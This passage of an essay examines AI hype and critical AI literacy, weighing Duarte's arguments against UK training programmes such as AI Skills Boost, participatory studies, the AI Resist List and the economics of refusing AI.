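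If she took those as signs of weak demand, they were misleading. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. The filing also gives some support to people who still expect a crash. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, and it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending.

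Investors can overpay for something that works, as they did for railways. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a co-founder of the Hype Studies group, said in a March 2026 interview that AI was "incapable of delivering the profit that it promises" (Hendrix, 2026, *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*). That may be right, but it is a claim about returns on investment, not about whether AI is useful. Salvaggio, a critic of the industry, warned in *Future Fatigue* (2025) that faith in a market crash can itself be part of the hype.

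The idea that the industry had greatly overstated AI's potential has held up less well. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also produced with AI. That month the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

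Given these results, some claims that sounded like hype in 2024 now look more like early forecasts. But the results don't vindicate every old prediction. Markelius and colleagues recall that in the 1960s Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, expected machines to be able to do any human job within twenty years.

The charge that extinction warnings exaggerate AI's capabilities has also partly weakened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the classic argument, that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, with the record of 2023 to 2025. Since then METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. This could be the beginning of an intelligence explosion, but it is not superintelligence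 and does not show that a more capable system would kill anyone.

People can also mislead the public by understating what AI does. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts talk about AI by whether people present AI as good or bad, how well they say it works and where they think it is heading. Her categories include AI Denial as well as AI Hype and AI Doom. Duarte's definition covers only overstatement, but her reason for objecting to overstatement applies equally to denial. For example, a union that believes AI doesn't work will negotiate badly over its members' jobs.

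False claims about particular products are as harmful as they were in 2024, and Duarte's definition is most useful for these claims because someone can test the product. A hospital cannot learn from a proof in number theory whether the triage software it is considering will spot a stroke. Famous successes may even make the problem worse, since a seller can call almost any software "AI" and benefit from the association.

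Her complaint about unequal power has become stronger. Very few organisations can commit to spending as much as Anthropic, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI already skews other debates about AI in the companies' favour. The public also depends on those companies for much of what it knows about AI. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's progress on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well be a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for others to judge whether a claim about the company's progress is hype.

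## From public understanding to a say in decisions

If people get much of their knowledge of AI from the companies that sell it, an obvious remedy is to teach them independently of those companies. Duarte wants this teaching to build critical AI literacy, which is the ability to operate AI and also to question if, when and how it should be used, and who gains from it. A housing officer needs only ordinary AI skills to get a chatbot to draft a letter to a tenant. Critical AI literacy would also help her ask whether a chatbot should be writing such letters, who checks them and what a tenant can do if a letter is wrong.

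### A poll with nine answers

The JRF essay by Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia makes the fullest case that this kind of knowledge gives people power. Its main evidence about the public is the 2023 government survey that listed nine risks. Humans losing control of AI came third, just behind a loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%).

The two authors conclude that the list limited what the public could say, so environmental damage could not be recorded as a public concern or influence policy as one. They also conclude that the answers reflect common narratives, including the existential-risk narrative, which they link to marketing and lobbying.

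The first conclusion is right, but it undermines the second. If the people who wrote the list decided what anyone could say, the answers are poor evidence of the stories the public had absorbed, and may better reflect the stories those writers had absorbed. Losing control of AI can also mean something ordinary. A woman who has seen an automated system stop her benefits, with no clerk able to override it, might choose that answer without thinking of extinction.

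Better AI literacy would not have solved the problem with the list either. An expert on data centres' water use would still have had to choose from the same nine options as everyone else. To change them, she would have needed a say in writing the questions.

### Does knowing more give people more power?

Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia borrow a pyramid of AI literacy from a review by Ng and colleagues, with "know" at the bottom and "create" at the top. They want everyone to reach at least the two lowest levels, knowing and understanding. People who do can see through narratives and make decisions that fit their own values as customers, employees or users of public services. Some will also join campaigns, some of which will succeed.

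Their evidence for the later steps comes from media literacy. In one study, a media literacy programme contributed to teenagers' intention to take part in civic life, and UNESCO reports that such teaching can increase participation in society. They write that "we might suppose" AI literacy programmes could do the same, but in the next paragraph they conclude that "the benefits are proven".

This evidence justifies "we might suppose", but it isn't proof. The analogy extends evidence about intentions to actions, about teenagers to the whole public, and about newspapers to systems that people often can't see. A reader needs only the newspaper to read it critically, but someone refused a loan may not know that an algorithm was involved.

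Even the U-turn on A-level grades, one of the essay's own examples, may have had little to do with AI literacy. Without knowing how the algorithm worked, pupils could compare the grade they got with the one their teachers had expected. This gave thousands of them the same grievance on the same day.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) came closer to testing Duarte's concern in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it, because they were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe. This supports her view that ignorance leaves people open to a sales pitch. Knowing more may make people harder to sell to, but to influence a decision they also need somewhere to use what they know, such as a union, a court or a public vote.

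### The dispute over AI Skills Boost

In June 2025 the British government announced a national programme of AI skills training. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data and AI, drafted an open letter in response, and Duarte and eight others helped improve it (Davies 2025, *Critical AI literacy for all*). The 70 signatories welcomed the government's £187 million for digital skills and AI education but wanted independent teaching for everyone, including parents, older people and marginalised communities. They pointed out that less than a quarter of the population felt decisions about AI represented their views and values.

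They also asked ministers to build on existing work, and praised Scotland's free online course, *Living with AI*, as an excellent example. We and AI had helped to create the course, so Duarte has an interest in where the money goes, though a much smaller one than Microsoft's or Google's.

Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied on 28 August. In her letter, which Davies (2025) quotes in *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens*, she agreed that being ready for AI "requires more than technical training". She wrote that her department was exploring how to expand independent courses and that officials would arrange a meeting. Davies reports in *Digital Skills* that ministers then changed jobs and the meeting never happened, despite reminders.

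On 28 January 2026 the UK government raised the target for its training programme, AI Skills Boost, from 7.5 million workers to 10 million by 2030. The government's *Free AI training for all* describes short courses, open to every adult, on using AI for tasks such as drafting text and office administration. Some take less than 20 minutes. It gives as a reason for the training that only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work.

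The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) makes the economic case for training. An average worker produces about £77,000 of value a year. If training raised that by 1% for 10 million people, the economy would gain more than £7.5 billion a year. The 1% is an assumption, and officials call the result "highly uncertain". They also cite IMF research that links AI skills to wages about 7.5–8% higher within the same occupation. But people with those skills may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and a 20-minute course may not teach the skills employers pay for.

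The programme is still easy to defend. A care worker whose employer brings in AI next month will need to use it whether or not she approves, and leaving her untrained would not give her a say in the decision. The official benchmark for the courses, the UK government's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026), includes "responsible and ethical skills". The government also set up a unit to study AI's effect on jobs, with an advisory panel that includes Mike Clancy, head of the union Prospect. Clancy said workers could benefit only if they had "a real voice in the process".

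Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) responded less than two weeks later in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*. They argued that the courses would make people better workers and consumers but would not teach them their rights, how to negotiate over AI or how to decide whether to use it at all. They also reported that the AI Skills Hub, the website that hosts the programme, listed courses that no longer existed and others that got British intellectual property law wrong.

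Their main criticism is sound. The benchmark covers the skills people need "to use simple AI tools at work", so it assumes that they will use these tools. A short module on ethics can teach someone to check a chatbot's answer without mentioning that the job could be done another way. The five authors are less convincing when they cite the AI companies' losses and the prediction that the bubble will burst, because workers should have a say over AI even if its makers are very profitable.

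The published results can't settle the argument because they don't measure whether anyone gained more influence over AI at work. The government counted 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. That total counts courses rather than people, and it includes courses taken by the partner companies' own staff. The Hub itself had 65,965 registered learners by 24 April, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan.

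The government has also paid for more local teaching. An earlier fund, due to end by 31 March 2026, supported 85 community-led projects in England. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces another ministerial answer, mentions an Age UK Westminster project that taught older people about AI. In November, four training projects in Barnsley won a total of more than £800,000, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). One will teach 140 people at manufacturing, engineering and construction firms to use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.

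Kate Dearden, the minister for the future of work, said people needed the skills "to help shape how it is used". This is closer to what the critics asked for than the January courses were, though it covers how people use AI and not whether they should. The next announcement, on 1 December, moved away from what they asked for. The government, in partnership with 17 technology and finance firms, offered small businesses free training alongside discounts on digital and AI tools. *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, closely resembles the marketing funnel that Duarte and her co-authors complained about.

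### What 47 people wanted from AI

We and AI has also taught people before they discussed AI policy. It supplied the literacy programme for a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. *Making good* (O’Keeffe, 2025) reports the views of 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, who varied in age, ethnic background and experience of AI. Local people worked as community researchers and provided places to meet.

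Participants accepted that AI mattered to the British economy, but saw growth as only one part of the public good. They doubted that a programme would do much good if it started from AI and then looked for social problems to solve. They wanted communities to have more control over how AI enters their lives.

The Institute's researchers turned these views into four expectations and developed them with participants at a final workshop in March 2025. AI should be fair and support people's abilities. It should care for human and community needs. It should take account of children and future generations. Organisations should use it considerately and "only where necessary and effective". This last expectation leaves room for not using AI at all, unlike the government's courses.

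The teaching could have influenced participants towards these conclusions. A group that spends the morning on the Dutch government's discriminatory benefit-fraud algorithm will probably have a different discussion in the afternoon from one that hears about cancer screening. The open letter defines critical AI literacy as including "the structural forces that shape" the technology, and it is hard to explain those without taking a political position. We and AI also campaigns on some of the questions that participants discussed.

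Some evidence suggests that the teaching did not create their scepticism. Carmi and colleagues cite an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 84% of the British public feared that the government would put its partnerships with big technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI. Such distrust is common among people who never took the programme. A purely hostile course would also be unlikely to leave people agreeing that AI is important to the economy.

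Company courses influence people too, because they start by assuming that everyone will use the product. Organisers of future discussions could test for the effect by giving randomly chosen groups different introductions, one written by critics and one by developers, and comparing the results. A simpler safeguard is to publish the teaching materials and invite people who disagree with We and AI to criticise them beforehand.

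### Four ways to challenge inevitability

People who understand AI well may still do nothing if they think its spread is settled. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, which Duarte wrote with five colleagues in 2025, collects examples of people who rejected that view. Kherroubi Garcia, one of the five, later roughly defined the four responses in the title. The examples below come from several sources.

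- Resisting means organising against AI technologies and practices because of the injustice they cause. In New Mexico, an environmental law centre sued Doña Ana County's commissioners on behalf of residents over Project Jupiter, a huge data centre planned for OpenAI's Stargate programme. The residents alleged that the county had broken transparency laws, as Molnar (2026) reports in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*.
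- Refusing is more local or individual. Sano-Franchini, McIntyre and Fernandes, whose work the 2025 paper cites, published a short guide in 2024 to refusing generative AI in the teaching of writing.
- Reclaiming means building AI around a community's own needs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, bought a powerful computer to train its own language tools while keeping control of its community's data, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).
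- Reimagining draws on older or marginalised kinds of knowledge to design different technology. The permacomputing movement, for example, wants to change computing's extractive relationship with people and the planet.

The categories overlap, and people use them differently. In *Against Inevitability*, Prins applies them to university teaching in Canada. For Prins, reclaiming means putting relationships and human expertise back at the centre of a course, which doesn't have to involve building AI.

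The four categories now organise the AI Resist List, a public database launched on 20 May 2026. The journalist Karen Hao created it with the Distributed AI Research Institute, We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. The list also groups cases by which of the industry's "pillars of support" they put pressure on, such as funding, data or labour. Ruth and Meyers (2026) name nine of these pillars in *Introducing the Resist List*. At launch, the list had roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", according to a post by Hao quoted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026).

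Molnar, of the Refugee Law Lab, reports that nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the rich West. One of the oddest is from Quilicura, a working-class district on the edge of Santiago, Chile. For 12 hours, residents answered 25,000 questions that people from 68 countries had typed into what looked like a chatbot. They wanted users to think about the burden chatbots place on communities like theirs.

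One successful refusal disproves the claim that nobody can refuse. But a list of cases chosen because people resisted can't show how often resistance works, and Molnar accepts that resistance may not be enough to correct the imbalance of power. The cases also differ a lot in what they achieved. A lawsuit might stop a data centre, whereas Quilicura's day as a chatbot mainly got attention. The list also includes Better Images of AI, so We and AI is partly documenting its own work.

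It is hard to argue in late 2026 that AI will stop improving or that most people will avoid it, but that doesn't make it inevitable that a particular county will host a data centre or that a school will buy a chatbot. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary who launched the January training, said, "Change is inevitable, but the consequences of change are not." So she agrees with Duarte that people can influence how AI affects them, but they disagree about whether people can also refuse it.

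### The cost of refusing

The most serious objection to Duarte's view is that competition may take away the choice of whether to use AI. Suppose two translation agencies would both prefer to keep their human translators. If one switches to AI and halves its prices, the other loses its clients unless it does the same. Each can see this coming, so both switch, even if their owners understand AI well and don't believe its spread is inevitable. As AI gets better at more kinds of work, refusing to use it will usually put a business at a greater disadvantage.

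Kendall applied similar reasoning to countries. "We are in a race for the future", she said in a January speech that the government published as *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026). The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

A rule that binds both agencies is a familiar solution to their problem. After a strike at the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente, a union of mental health workers in California began pressing for a state law to stop AI systems from offering therapy unless a licensed professional remains responsible. Every provider in the state would have to comply, so none would lose patients to a local rival for doing so. Prins suggests that resistance may not have to be collective. A lecturer who controls her own assignments can resist alone, but the translators would need to act together.

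Rules are harder to agree between countries, so the objection still largely holds there. But competition doesn't decide everything. A benefits office doesn't compete for claimants, so it can reject a bad system without going out of business. Countries can also choose whose AI they depend on. In October 2026 the government added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, and Narayan argued that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Adopting AI fastest is also an odd goal, because useless software counts towards it as much as useful software.

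### Consultation after the decision

A government can also invite the public to take part after it has made up its mind. The discussion may be friendly and well run, and the organisers can then cite it as proof of public support. To tell whether people had any influence, it helps to know who chose the question, whether participants could say no, and whether anyone in power had to respond.

"Making good" was independent of government. But ministers had no duty to act on the findings, and they published their AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, two months before the final workshop. O'Keeffe quotes the technology secretary of the time, who told Parliament that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence". A minister who talks like this has already decided what to do. O'Keeffe also presents public input partly as a way to avoid a backlash. That argument may well get a minister's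 attention, but it gives them little reason to keep listening once people feel reassured.

Molnar wants the people most affected by AI to be "ultimate decision-makers" instead of "perfunctory consultees". It isn't obvious who those people are. In Doña Ana County, elected commissioners approved the data centre, and the residents who sued them may or may not speak for most of their neighbours. Giving a community a veto can protect it from a powerful company, but it can also let a determined minority block something most people want.

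People can gain real influence without having the final say. In Japan, a union wanted IBM to disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and took the case to a Tokyo labour commission. The two sides reached agreements in the union's favour, though the union did not take over IBM's pay system. The union had a specific demand and a public body that could hear it. It also had to know enough about AI to ask for the data, which is where Duarte's link between literacy and power looks most convincing.
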